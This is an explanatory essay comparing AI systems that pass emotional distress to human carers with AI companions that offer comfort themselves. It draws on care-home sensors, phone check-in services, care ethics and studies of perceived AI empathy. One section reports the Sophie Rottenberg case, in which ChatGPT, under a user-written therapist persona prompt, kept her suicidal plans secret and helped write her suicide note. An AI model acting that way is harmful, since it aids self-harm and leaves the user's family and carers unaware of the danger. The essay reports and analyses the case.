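# AI that passes emotional distress to human carers, compared with AI that gives comfort itself

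## What it means for an AI system to pass distress to a person

AI systems now used around people in distress include sensors in care-home bedrooms, automated phone calls to older people who live alone, chatbots, talking dolls and robots. Their designers must decide whether the system should bring in a carer when someone is upset or offer comfort itself. A carer here means anyone who gives care, paid or unpaid, such as a nurse, care-home worker, relative, friend or crisis-line counsellor. The choice matters most when no other human is in the room, which in a care home is mostly at night.

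In many care homes, nobody would know that a resident was awake and crying at 3 a.m. until the next round. NHS England, describing a sensor project at the charity Friends of the Elderly, says that care workers traditionally go into residents' rooms several times a night, which disturbs sleep and can still miss what happens between visits.

If her room has a sound sensor of the kind that project used, the software filters out background noise, compares what remains with the sounds she usually makes, and classifies the crying as abnormal for her. The system then sends an alert to the night nurse's handheld device, without speaking to the woman. The nurse finishes with someone else, goes to her room, sits on the edge of the bed and asks what is wrong.

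If there is a companion robot on her bedside table instead, it detects the crying, speaks to her, asks what woke her and perhaps plays a song she likes. She answers it, and after twenty minutes she may or may not be calmer. Unless the robot has a reporting function, the nurse learns nothing about it, and the day staff find out only if the woman tells them.

The sensor is an escalation-first design, which means it responds to distress mainly by bringing in a person and gives little or no comfort itself. The robot is a companionship design, built to give comfort, company or emotional support itself. A robot with a comfort-then-connect design would talk to her for a while and also try to get the nurse, or get her sister on the phone in the morning.

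### The chain every escalation has to complete

Escalation means any step by which an AI system brings a person into a situation it has judged distressing or dangerous. Hospital staff use the word in a similar way. *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units* describes rapid response systems, the hospital arrangements for patients who suddenly get worse, as having two limbs. In the afferent limb, staff spot abnormal vital signs and call for help. The efferent limb is the response. A system can detect every problem and still help nobody, so it is useful to divide the process further. For distress, the stages are signal, inference, threshold, choice of recipient, message, human response and follow-up.

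The signal is whatever the machine receives from the person. If a person cries silently, a microphone picks up nothing. In the Friends of the Elderly project, some couples shared a room, so the developers had to work out which partner had made which noise. They adjusted the model and matched alerts against each resident's care notes. People with dementia sometimes take monitoring devices off or swap them with one another, according to *The Moral and Gender Implications of Measures Used to Modulate the Mobility*, a review of measures that restrict where residents can go. Some systems also let residents stop the signal. In a trial of sound sensors in the English county of Dorset, residents could withdraw consent by turning the sensor off, according to the Local Government Association's *Dorset Council*.

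Next the system has to infer something about the person from the signal. Inferring an emotional state from face, voice, body signals, behaviour or text is called affect recognition, but many night sensors do much less. They detect when a night sounds different from others and leave staff to work out why, which can be an advantage. At a dementia home in Malvern, an alert sent night staff to a resident in distress. They called an ambulance, and the resident had in fact suffered a cardiac arrest. NHS England presents this as a success story, and it is only one case, but it shows that a system that only soothed the resident might have missed the emergency.

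The threshold is how unusual or how bad things must be before the system alerts a person. Sanctuary Care, which runs care homes in Britain, describes a system that alerts staff when the sound in a room rises above or falls below a level set for that resident. The upper level must be low enough to catch quiet weeping but high enough that staff aren't called for every cough. A threshold can also be a number of unanswered calls. Asia Business Daily reported that in Yangcheon-gu, a district of Seoul, an AI service phones people who live alone. An unanswered call is followed by two more at ten-minute intervals, and then staff go to the home. A shorter wait would bring help sooner to someone lying on the floor, but it would also send staff to more homes where the person is only out shopping.

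Choosing whom to alert is easy in a care home at 3 a.m., because the night nurse is on duty, but much harder in a private home. *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship* (Jenkins and Draper, 2015) reports on 21 focus groups with older people and their carers in Britain, France and the Netherlands. They discussed Louis, a fictional 75-year-old who falls often and won't let his robot alert the relatives who look after him. Participants disagreed about how much say those relatives should have, and several wanted his sons to make the decisions rather than his daughters-in-law, even though the women did just as much of the caring. A badly chosen recipient can also make distress harder to detect, because people may change their behaviour to avoid triggering alerts. *Distant Presence* (Iversen, Redmalm and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews by Berridge with older people who had sensors at home and policed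 their own behaviour to avoid bothering their families with needless alerts.

Systems differ in how much information they give the recipient. A nurse who receives only "Alert, room 12" knows where to go but not what might be wrong. The Friends of the Elderly homes linked their sensors to residents' care records so that an alert could include possible reasons from the day's notes. This helps night staff who did not look after the resident that day. In the South Korean phone service CareCall, social workers can access the call recordings and an analysis of them, according to CLOVA (2024), the AI brand behind the service. A fuller message helps the recipient respond better, but it may disclose more than the person meant to share.

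Then a human has to respond. Iversen and colleagues filmed a Swedish care worker listening to a resident's story when an alarm went off on the worker's phone. The resident faltered and, as the worker looked down at the screen, told the rest of the story to the researcher. In another scene, a worker silenced an alarm without checking it because she knew that nobody lived in that room. The researchers call this "alarm competence". They also saw delays and non-responses that looked more like alarm fatigue, the tendency of staff to respond more slowly, or not at all, when many alerts prove false or trivial. Counting unanswered alarms would not distinguish the two. Hospital staff sometimes fail to respond even to signs of physical deterioration, where the triggers are numbers on a chart. *Multi-Tiered Observation and Response Charts* gives a figure of about 22 per cent for the share of rapid-response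 calls in which staff had failed to act on a preset trigger.

Follow-up is the easiest step to forget. Someone has to find out whether the visit helped and whether the same thing will happen tomorrow. Night staff often talk with residents about their worries in the quiet hours. Medical Xpress (2013) relays advice from a nursing journal that they share these worries with the day staff, so that residents get help changing whatever is troubling them. Otherwise, the sensor will page the next night's nurse about the same grief, and she won't know what her colleagues have already learned.

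### Referral, notification and handoff

Escalation takes three forms, which differ in how much they leave to the person in distress. In a referral, the system tells that person whom to contact. A chatbot makes a referral when it responds to a suicidal message with a helpline number, and getting help then depends on someone in a very bad state deciding to ring. In a notification, the system or its operator tells a third person that someone may need help. The night sensor does this, and so does ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, which alerts somebody the user has named beforehand. In a handoff, a human takes over the conversation or the care, as when a counsellor steps into a chat.

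One form can lead to another. The sensor's notification becomes a handoff once the nurse sits down on the bed. But a company can easily blur the forms when it describes its safeguards. A count of referrals is a particularly weak measure, because an operator can log every helpline number its chatbot displays without knowing whether anybody called.

### From alarm to companion

Devices that only raise an alarm are at one end of the range. Bed and floor-pressure sensors that could alert a nurse's pager were on the market well before the current wave of AI. *Enhancing Quality of Resident Care and Staff Efficiency* describes a newer sensor that goes under the bed and connects to the nurse-call system, so that staff can see a resident's vital signs and whether she is in bed without opening the door. Such a sensor can detect that she is up, but not that she is miserable. Night monitoring of this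 general kind is common. Väisänen, Karhulahti-Nordström and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Technology Use Alleviate Workforce Needs in Finnish Assisted Living Services?* that about 41 per cent of assisted-living units in Finland use it. The systems they studied contained no AI.

Sound sensors go a step further because they can detect crying or a call for help. BCP Council's *Acoustic monitoring in care homes pilot shows reduction* (2026) reports that two thirds of the six homes in the Dorset trial cut their scheduled night checks afterwards. Even a simple alarm therefore changes how often a person enters the room, and in this case it replaced scheduled visits with visits prompted by an alert.

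Check-in services for people who live alone fall between passing distress to a person and giving comfort directly, and two South Korean examples divide the work in opposite ways. Busan Metropolitan City describes a project in which sensors track sleep and daily activity around the clock, while social welfare staff make a weekly phone call. In CareCall, software makes the calls and human teleoperators read the conversation logs. *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI* (Jo, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) reports on focus groups and interviews with the service's users, developers and teleoperators. The software asks about health but also chats about hobbies, with the stated aim of easing loneliness. This mixture caused some confusion, as users came to expect help with social services that the software could not provide, and the teleoperators had to deal with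 the requests. CareCall launched in one district of Busan in November 2021, and about three years later 128 of the country's 229 cities, counties and districts had adopted it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver's 'AI Check-in Calls' for Elderly Living Alone Adopted by Over Half*.

General-purpose chatbots are closer to the companion end. They will talk with an unhappy person for hours, and the helpline number is often the only route from that conversation to another human. Companion robots are at the far end. They include Paro, a robotic seal, and the talking dolls now common among older South Koreans. Geo News' *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026) describes Bang Chun-ja, 78, who lives alone and says she prefers her doll to people. The doll greets her when she comes home and sings to her.

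A device's cuddly appearance doesn't determine where it belongs on this range. Sharkey and Sharkey's *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care* mentions a Japanese retirement home whose robot teddy bears timed how long residents took to answer spoken questions and could alert staff to unexpected changes. The bears looked like companions but worked as monitors for much of the time.

### Who notices and who gives

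Care ethics has terms for this division of labour. In *Creating Caring Institutions*, the political scientist Joan Tronto (2010) describes four phases of care that she developed with her colleague Berenice Fisher. "Caring about" is recognising a need, and "caring for" is taking responsibility for meeting it. "Care-giving" is the work of meeting it. "Care-receiving" is the response of the person cared for, which helps the others learn whether the care met the need. In *The Deeply Political Act of Caring*, Tronto (2016) gives each phase its own virtue: attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness.

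The seven links fit these phases fairly well. Signal, inference and threshold belong to caring about. The choice of recipient and the message should produce caring for, but they can fail. If an alert goes to four phones, each person may assume that another has gone. The nurse on the edge of the bed is giving care, and the follow-up shows how the woman received it. A companion robot both notices the distress and gives the care, and it can register whether the crying stops. Responsibility is harder to assign, though if the woman is worse at four o'clock, her family will want an explanation from the home.

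Tronto does not require one person to carry out all four phases. She points out that those who recognise a need are often not those who take responsibility for it, and that care goes well when the phases fit together. So the arrangement is not objectionable merely because a sensor notices distress and a nurse gives comfort. Tronto also argues that people, including experts and care receivers, disagree about needs, and that an institution that treats needs as fixed is likely to do harm. This is more awkward for designers, because whoever set the threshold settled part of the question before the woman cried, by deciding how much crying counts.

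The field is divided over whether machines may comfort people in distress or should only notice the distress. Those who would bring in a person first want machines to detect distress and fetch someone to give the comfort. Defenders of companionship designs hold that a machine may give the comfort itself, especially when no one else will. Supporters of comfort-then-connect want the machine to steady the person in the moment and then work towards human contact. A fourth camp objects to machines monitoring people for distress at all.

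People's opinions often mix the two approaches. For *Designing for Caregiving*, Stegner and Mutlu (2022) interviewed staff at a senior living facility in the American Midwest, who wanted robots to monitor residents' mental states but doubted that a robot should give the comfort. One of the study's drawings shows the arrangement they had in mind, in which a robot finds a resident upset and alerts a carer, who sits with her while the robot does other chores. But one staff member also imagined a robot having to help an agitated resident calm down before it could continue its task.

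Some of this disagreement is about values, which no trial will settle, but a good deal of it is about facts. An escalation-first design depends on how well the machine can recognise distress without flooding staff with false alarms, and on whether carers have time to come and can do something useful when they arrive. The case for companionship depends on whether people feel better after comfort from a robot or chatbot, whether that lasts, and whether they end up seeing more or less of other people. Comfort-then-connect depends on all of this, and on whether people who feel somewhat better still make the call. Jenkins and Draper also point out that an older person may benefit less from a companion if she doesn't trust it to keep things from the care team, in which case adding an alert to a robot would make it less comforting.

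## The case for bringing in a person

People who want AI to call a person and leave the comforting to them argue mainly from what they think care is. They worked out most of the argument long before chatbots could hold a conversation. *In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006), by a philosopher and an aged-care consultant, gave an early and uncompromising version. Parts of it have dated, such as the claim that no robot could hold a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours. Users of the companion app Character.ai spent an average of 93 minutes a day on it in 2024, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI chatbots replace real human connection*. But most of the paper's argument doesn't depend on robots being boring.

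Supporters of bringing in a person argue that care needs someone who can feel for the other person and who answers for what they do, and that a machine can only imitate this. On this view, people may be satisfied enough by the imitation that they, or those around them, stop looking for human care. Meanwhile, nobody who could visit, treat or stay with the distressed person knows that anything is wrong.

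### Being moved and being answerable

Sparrow and Sparrow begin with small gestures, such as taking the hand of a friend in pain, stroking her forehead or crying with her. They think these gestures make sense because the person making them is also mortal and also suffers. Sometimes nobody can do anything about the pain, and the only fitting response is to acknowledge that one shares the same frailty. A robot has no frailty to share, so in their view even a perfect copy of the gesture would not be the same response. They allow that there would be nothing wrong with the friendship of a robot that really had such feelings, but they think such a robot is highly unlikely.

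Sherry Turkle, the MIT sociologist who wrote *Alone Together*, has studied people's attachments to machines for decades. In *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?*, an interview with Laine Perfas (2026), she says that even after the best conversation with ChatGPT, "it doesn't care if you cook pasta or kill yourself".

Another argument for bringing in a person is that counsellors have responsibilities that chatbots lack. A lawyer told Scripps News that American law requires a counsellor to act when a patient talks of hurting themselves or someone else, but that AI platforms, which are unlicensed, have no such obligation. In a post for BACP, the British counselling association, a trainee counsellor argues that a chatbot can sound caring but "carries no responsibility if its words make things worse". The trainee had written to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to ask whether it accepts a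 duty of care now that people in crisis turn to its product first.

One reply to the claim about feeling is that comfort happens in the person who receives it. If the woman crying at 3 a.m. stops shaking and gets back to sleep, her relief is real whether or not the comforter felt anything. People also take comfort from music and old letters. Professional carers can't be moved by everyone they comfort. A nurse answering her ninth alert of the night may hold a resident's hand while thinking about the next alert. Sparrow and Sparrow concede that, other things being equal, it is better for people to be happy than sad. To counter the reply, they have to show that the woman needs more than comfort.

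Responsibility seems a better reason than empathy for bringing in a person. Others can be held responsible for what a machine does: a care home can answer for its robot, and bereaved families are already suing AI companies over their chatbots. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, whereas a counsellor has a duty to the patient during the session, when the counsellor can still act. Legislators could weaken this argument by giving the companies a duty to act during the conversation.

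In *Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care*, Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues (2023) used Tronto's four phases of care to review 18 studies of humanoid robots in residential care. They found that the robots could not match human carers' attentiveness and sometimes made more work for staff, though robots could also add to care. Their search ended in March 2022, before the current generation of chatbots, so the finding about attentiveness may not apply to a machine that follows a conversation well. They also argue that we should judge the conduct of a robot's designers as well as that of the carers who use it. The review draws on the philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe, who replaced Tronto's responsiveness with reciprocity. By that standard, the carer and the person receiving care must respond to each other, so it isn't enough for the carer to notice how the care was received.

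### The deception argument

If a machine can only imitate care, then someone who feels cared for by it is mistaken. Sparrow and Sparrow's best-known argument starts from this point, holding that people feel loved by a robot because they believe, consciously or not, that it has properties it lacks. But most people want to have friends, not just to believe they have them. Sparrow and Sparrow borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a machine offers a convincing illusion of a much better life. Most people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about how things are as well as how things feel. So the robot makes its owner happier without making her better off, and whoever builds it for that purpose is manipulating her. Sparrow and Sparrow add that she has a duty, though a minor one, to see the world accurately.

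Turkle makes the same criticism of chatbots. She calls their use of the first person their "original sin" because there is no "I" there and people are biologically disposed to respond as if there were.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2012), in *Granny and the robots*, share many of these worries but think the deception charge "oversimplifies the issue". An old woman can enjoy talking to a robot seal while knowing what it is, much as a theatre audience weeps for a character they know is fictional. The Sharkeys cite research by Turkle and colleagues on children who played with two MIT robots, Cog and Kismet. The researchers showed the children the machinery and explained how it worked, but the children still regarded the robots as possible friends.

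That result suggests that the attachment didn't depend on ignorance. But Sparrow and Sparrow include unconscious reactions among the delusions they object to, so they could say that the children's mistake had survived the explanation. The problem is that almost nothing would then count as being undeceived. They do consider people who enjoy a robot without illusions, and compare their pleasure to having an interesting view from the window. That comparison suits a toy dog better than a system that remembers what someone said about her sister last week.

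In Robert Sparrow's later work, his argument relies much less on deception. In *Robots in aged care* (2015), he imagines a windowless nursing home staffed entirely by robots. The residents chat and laugh with their robot companions, and no outsider has set foot in the building for five years. He grants that they may be happier than residents of a real home with too few staff, some of them curt or rude. He still calls the place a dystopia, because the residents lack recognition and respect, which he thinks belong in any decent life. To be recognized is to be acknowledged by others as a particular person and a valued member of the community. To be respected is to have your aims count for as much as anyone else's. Both consist in relationships between people, so a machine cannot supply them, however well it behaves. Sparrow holds that a resident with severe dementia is worse off without them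 even if she never notices.

This version survives the objection about willing make-believe, but it is strange to weigh a good that makes no difference the woman could ever detect against twenty minutes of relief. Human staff often withhold recognition too. Sharkey and Sharkey quote a woman who found her husband almost in tears in hospital because he had been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half. The nurse told her not to worry, since they would have changed the sheets. The Sharkeys suggest that a robotic wheelchair that took him to the toilet when he asked might have spared him that.

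Sparrow answers that when human carers neglect someone like this, people recognise it as a moral failing. That is true, and it gives the wife someone to complain to, but it would not have helped her husband during the hour and a half. Sparrow also takes seriously the idea that some people might choose a robot, particularly for bathing or dressing, where another person's presence embarrasses them. He replies that people choose from the options they have and adapt their wishes to poor ones, so older people in a country that spends its money on robots instead of carers' wages may well say they are content with robots.

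### Being needed

The psychologist Routledge (2026), in *I've spent 25 years studying loneliness*, argues that belonging depends as much on what we do for other people as on what they do for us, which is why people can be lonely among others who are kind to them. He thinks enthusiasts for AI companions miss this because they treat connection as a resource that a person gets from kind and attentive others, and that a well-designed chatbot could therefore provide. In his research on nostalgia, the memories that people return to most are of caring for someone or being part of something larger, and hardly ever of personal achievement. A chatbot doesn't need anyone, so it cannot give its user the sense of mattering. It also doesn't choose to help, whereas a volunteer who gives up an afternoon for a stranger's family does, and the family may want to do the same for others. Routledge also cites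 a trial in which students who texted a human stranger became less lonely and those who texted a chatbot did not.

Sparrow and Sparrow had noticed something similar in robot pets. Friends and animals are absorbing partly because their demands are unpredictable and often inconvenient. A designer can make a robot sulk when its owner neglects it, but the owner doesn't have to meet its demands because she can switch it off, which is one of the advertised advantages of a robot over a dog.

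Even so, designers have had some success at making people feel needed. Turkle traces the appeal of artificial companions to Tamagotchis, Furbies and the robotic seal Paro. She learned from them that people come to love what they nurture. Routledge could answer that the seal doesn't really need its owner, but he would then be relying on the deception argument again.

A more awkward problem with using Routledge's point to support alerts is that the night nurse doesn't need the resident either, at least not in the way a friend does. She comes because it is her shift. Routledge's point is a reason to prefer the resident's sister to a professional, and it applies more to loneliness over months than to one bad night. A system designed around this point would look for ways the resident could be useful to somebody, which an alert to the nurses' station doesn't do.

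### The substitution argument

Even if a machine's comfort is worth something, it could do harm by displacing human contact that is worth more. This may happen because the people around the distressed person change their behaviour. Sharkey and Sharkey imagine a family easing its guilt by saying, "Don't worry about Granny, she's got the robot to talk to".

Sparrow and Sparrow expect managers to reason in much the same way. When they wrote, staff accounted for 75 to 80 per cent of operating costs in Australian high-care homes, so a manager who has to save money will cut staff hours wherever a machine allows it, whatever its designers intended. They worry even about robot vacuum cleaners, because a human cleaner is often one of the few people an isolated resident talks to. Sparrow later argued that if robots are being built because there won't be enough carers, they solve the problem only by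 taking carers' places, so advocates can't also promise that the amount of human contact will stay the same.

According to its publisher, Turkle's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026) argues that the more emotional care people expect from chatbots, the less they expect from each other and the less they give. Talking to a friend about misery is embarrassing and sometimes goes badly. Someone who can get most of the relief from a chatbot without the embarrassment has less reason to try.

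The strength of this argument depends on what the machine would replace, since someone who has no visitors can't lose visits to it. The Brookings commentary admits that artificial love may feel better than no love to someone in deep isolation, but calls for investment in human connection. Sharkey and Sharkey point out that a prisoner in solitary confinement might benefit from a robot companion but would benefit far more from a friendly social environment. Sparrow and Sparrow argue that asking older people whether they would prefer a robot to no carer misrepresents the choice, since a society can also pay for more human care or offer shorter human visits. They propose a deliberative poll, in which a representative group of older people would question roboticists and critics at length before voting, and they predict that the group would reject most of the proposed robots. Turkle likewise blames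 the shortage of staff on political choices about funding. Governments can fairly be asked to fund more human care, but that is less use to a care home manager who has only tonight's staff.

Some robots also seem to have led to more human contact. Sharkey and Sharkey describe a Japanese study by Wada and Shibata in which care-home residents talked to one another more after the robot seal Paro arrived. They also cite a case report of an 84-year-old man who talked much more to his children once he had a robot dog to show them. They suggest that a companion robot could track how much human contact its owner has and alert carers if she is being neglected. Requiring this feature would be one way to address the concern that robots replace human contact.

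The same argument also counts against escalation-first designs, though their supporters tend to overlook this. Sparrow and Sparrow warn that remote monitoring can replace regular visits and let relationships of trust lapse, although they welcome it where visits are intrusive. The reduced night checks in Dorset could fit either description. Fewer checks help a resident who sleeps better as a result, but one who lay awake and liked seeing a face at the door loses that contact, and she may not make enough noise to bring a carer to her room.

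### Sophie Rottenberg

The remaining premise is that some distress calls for practical help that a conversation cannot supply, such as a change of medication, a hospital bed or someone to stay in the house overnight. Machines can provide a little of this help. Sharkey and Sharkey describe a flat fitted out for a man with dementia, where the system turned off the cooker and lit the way to the toilet at night. If he approached the front door, it played a recording of his daughter encouraging him to go back to bed. If he went out anyway, it alerted the staff, because someone then had to go after him.

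People who hold this view often cite the death of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who had worked as a public health policy analyst. She died by suicide in February 2025, while living with her parents. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that five months later her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT on Rottenberg's laptop. Much of it was about recipes and job applications, but Rottenberg had also used a prompt from Reddit to make ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry, and she told it things she was keeping from her human therapist.

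Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, published parts of her daughter's conversations with ChatGPT in *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (The New York Times, 2025). Around early November, Rottenberg wrote that she was planning to kill herself, and ChatGPT urged her to reach out to someone immediately. At other times it recommended professional help, a safety plan and 988, the American crisis line. At one point she replied that she hadn't told anyone about her suicidal thoughts and didn't intend to. ChatGPT later helped her with the note she left for her parents.

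NPR's headline isn't quite accurate. Reiley writes that Rottenberg told her parents in December that she was suicidal, but presented the crisis as temporary and told them not to worry. Her father is a psychologist who studies depression. People who wanted to help, and knew something about how, were in the same house, but they didn't know how bad things were.

Reiley's comments to NPR are an example of the substitution argument. She said that without the chatbot there would probably have been more "spillover" into her daughter's relationships with real people, and that Rottenberg might be alive. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, criticised ChatGPT for answering Rottenberg's requests without exploring why she wouldn't tell her therapist. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, said that someone who intends to die needs a connection to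 a trained human, and suggested that a trained person might join the conversation directly.

The case is good evidence that an AI can keep making referrals for months without any human learning what the user has told it. It is weaker evidence against companionship designs, since ChatGPT did keep telling her to contact people. Scripps News reported that her prompt forbade referrals to professionals and that ChatGPT seemed to comply, but the published extracts contain several such referrals. According to the wording Reiley gave RNZ's *The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note*, the prompt ended by telling Harry above all not to betray the user's confidence. ChatGPT followed that instruction. It notified no one, and no human took over.

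Nobody can say what another design would have done. Reiley told Scripps News that "we won't and can't know" whether her daughter would otherwise have confided in a person, which is a safer judgement than the one she later gave NPR. Deaths are also more likely to come to light than cases where a chatbot helped, because families search the laptops of people who have died, while someone who felt better after talking to a chatbot has no reason to show anyone the log.

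Reiley asks in her essay whether Harry should have been able to report the danger to someone who could intervene. An alert in November would have given Rottenberg's parents about three months' warning, and they would very likely have acted on it. But Reiley also suspects that her daughter hid the worst from her human therapist because the therapist could have had her committed to hospital. If Rottenberg had known that Harry would report her, she might have told Harry no more than she told the therapist.

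## The case for AI that gives comfort itself

Rottenberg had parents, a close friend and a therapist whom an alert could have reached. Supporters of companionship designs usually start with people who have nobody like that. In Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025), the psychologist Paul Bloom describes an 80-year-old with dementia who repeats things and is hard to talk to, and whose family never visits. A chatbot would keep talking to this person for hours. "What could be better?" Bloom asks. A sensor in the same flat could detect crying but would have no relative to alert.

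### Scarce attention, and shame

Paul Bloom wrote in a July 2025 New Yorker essay, "A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem," that a chatbot can be better company than plenty of humans, and that we should ask what it could do for lonely people before recoiling from the idea. Some people can pay for therapy and some have loving families, but in Bloom's view most get little attention from anyone.

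Human sympathy is also uneven. *In praise of empathic AI*, a 2024 paper by Inzlicht, Cameron, Bloom and a colleague, argues that AI could improve people's welfare by expressing empathy. It acknowledges serious pitfalls but points out that AI can simulate empathy without human biases. People feel more for those who look like them or speak their language, and Bloom thinks an AI therapist would be less likely than a human one to hold a patient's accent against them. That may be optimistic, since AI learns from human writing. It is safer to claim that AI has more stamina than a night nurse answering her ninth alert. "AI doesn't get tired," the researcher Dariya Ovsyannikova says in the University of Toronto's *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders*.

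AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025) reports that the time an average American spent with friends fell from an hour a day in 2003 to 20 minutes in 2020. It also cites a 2021 report in which nearly half of Americans said they had three friends or fewer. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Meta, has used a similar figure to argue for AI friends and therapists. His argument is much stronger for the smaller group who have no one to ring than for people with three friends.

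Other people have someone to ring but don't, because they are ashamed or, like the older people Berridge interviewed, don't want to be a bother. An AI that alerts a carer brings about the shame or bother they were trying to avoid. *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* concedes much of this, acknowledging that asking someone for empathy is often an imposition and that people who ask for sympathy often get unwelcome advice.

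*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that people disclose more to a chatbot, perhaps because they don't expect it to criticise them. In one experiment it describes, people who talked about their feelings for 25 minutes benefited whether they believed they were talking to a machine or a person. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) ran experiments on judgement and emotional support from AI. Their results fitted their theory, but they studied only minor everyday upsets among American adults recruited online, and measured the effects immediately afterwards. People who tell a chatbot about a bad day at work may not tell it about a plan to kill themselves, although Rottenberg did.

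Supporters also object to withholding comfort for the sake of an ideal of human care. Coghlan (2021), in *Robots and the Possibility of Humanistic Care*, quotes a nurse who looked after people dying of Ebola. Many of the children were alone in the isolation area because their relatives had died or had not caught the disease. They couldn't see the nurses' faces, and the nurses could touch them only with gloves on. The nurse sometimes felt "trapped inside the body of a robot". Coghlan imagines a soft-armed robot that could hold patients when staff are too exhausted or too hampered by protective equipment to do so. Anyone who objects to using such a robot needs to propose another way to comfort these children.

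### Comfort without feeling

Sparrow would answer that the robot comforts the child with an illusion. Coghlan accepts much of Sparrow's view, holding that robots have no inner life and that only humans can fully give "humanistic care". In this kind of care, a carer shows a suffering person sympathetic understanding and solidarity as a fellow human being. It goes beyond functional care, such as lifting or feeding, and is more specific than affective care, which includes anything a carer does to improve someone's emotional state.

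Coghlan claims that a robot can still express humanistic care. If its face, voice and touch are humanlike enough, they may evoke human compassion so strongly that a frightened patient takes comfort from them. The comfort has to come from the compassion that the behaviour expresses. A jacket that squeezes its wearer can be as calming as a hug, but it doesn't qualify because it expresses no compassion. Enough other people would also have to see compassion in the robot's behaviour. A patient might imagine that a hospital pillow was embracing her, but others could make little sense of the idea that a pillow expresses compassion.

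On this account the patient doesn't have to believe the robot feels anything. She responds to the appearance of a kind of care that she knows comes from human life. Coghlan adds that people take comfort from plenty of things that have no feelings, such as the sound of a stream.

The stream is a weak comparison, because few people hear sympathy in it. An old letter from a friend is closer, but the friend wrote it to the person reading it. A chatbot's words also come from people, and in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the Dartmouth psychologist Mark Thornton attributes AI's apparent empathy mostly to collective human intelligence. Yet none of the people whose writing the model learned from was thinking of the woman crying at 3 a.m. Coghlan answers the deception argument well by explaining how a machine could comfort her without fooling her. She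 still wouldn't be recognised by another person, which Sparrow came to think mattered more. Coghlan doesn't claim that she would, and leaves open whether anyone should build such robots.

The account also fits some machines better than others. Coghlan thinks expressive care needs a strongly humanlike body, which rules out Paro and probably the talking dolls, while a chatbot has only humanlike words. *Robots Like Me*, a 2018 defence of care robots, argues that a robot may only need to behave "as if" it cares, because care from humans doesn't always have to be heartfelt to do someone good.

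Bloom says that there is "nobody home" in a chatbot, and that its user loses the intrinsic value of dealing with a real person. He thinks AI companions can appeal to people simply by acting as if they care. Several groups of researchers have tested that claim.

### What people make of a machine's sympathy

The review *AI-Generated Empathy* reports that people rate text written by AI as more empathic than text written by humans, but rate a text as less empathic when they think AI wrote it.

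Ovsyannikova and colleagues showed the first effect in four experiments with 556 participants. Each participant read short accounts of good and bad experiences, along with one human reply and one GPT-4 reply to each, and rated the compassion of each reply from 1 to 5. In the first experiment, the human replies came from the five most empathic of ten writers. The AI replies averaged 4.08 and the human replies 3.50. In the third experiment, crisis-line volunteers from the Distress Centres of Greater Toronto wrote the human replies, which averaged 3.47, compared with 4.08 for the AI replies. The gap was larger for accounts of bad experiences.

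About half of the participants in the third experiment knew which replies came from AI. AI's lead was 0.38 points among them, compared with 0.83 among those who didn't know. So the label reduced AI's lead by more than half but didn't eliminate it.

These results are weaker evidence about crisis counsellors than the headline suggests. The raters judged replies to other people's problems. The volunteers, who normally talk to callers on the phone, had to write a single reply to a written prompt, so they couldn't ask a question and respond to the answer.

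In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 participants to measure the effect of labelling a reply as human or AI. All the replies were written by AI. In the first study, 725 people described a recent emotional experience, waited a minute and read a reply. Those who believed that another participant had written it found it more empathic than those who knew it came from AI. The difference was fairly modest, at about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.34). Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study at Stanford with 272 people and a newer model, and found a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. On average, both of Zhao's groups still found the replies empathic.

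Rubin and colleagues found that the penalty came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. A chatbot may therefore be penalised less for showing that it understands someone's problem than for saying it shares their pain. Participants also gave lower ratings to supposedly human replies when they suspected that AI had helped. Similarly, in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice labelled as coming from a human and AI together no higher for empathy than advice labelled as coming from AI alone. A counsellor who uses AI to draft comforting replies could lose much of the advantage of being human.

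*Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) suggests a reason why people mark down a machine's sympathy. When a person shows real empathy, the recipient learns something about how close the two of them are and whether that person will stay committed. A sister who stays on the phone for an hour tonight, for example, will probably pick up next week as well. Automated empathy takes little effort to produce, so it carries less of this information. If the explanation is right, people who do this aren't simply prejudiced against machines.

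People who use an AI companion normally know it is a machine, so the most relevant results come from studies that told people whether a human or an AI wrote each reply. These results conflict. Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that labelled AI replies still scored higher than human ones, but by a smaller margin. They also describe an earlier study in which people received accurately labelled replies about their own situations and felt equally heard by humans and AI. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* covers an experiment with therapy transcripts, in which raters scored the AI transcripts higher until they learned the true sources, then gave the human ones much higher scores.

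People outside experiments usually choose whom to turn to. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose whether each reply would come from a human or from AI. Across four studies, participants chose the human 57 to 62 per cent of the time. But they rated the AI replies as more empathetic, said those replies made them feel more heard, and even thought the AI had put in more effort.

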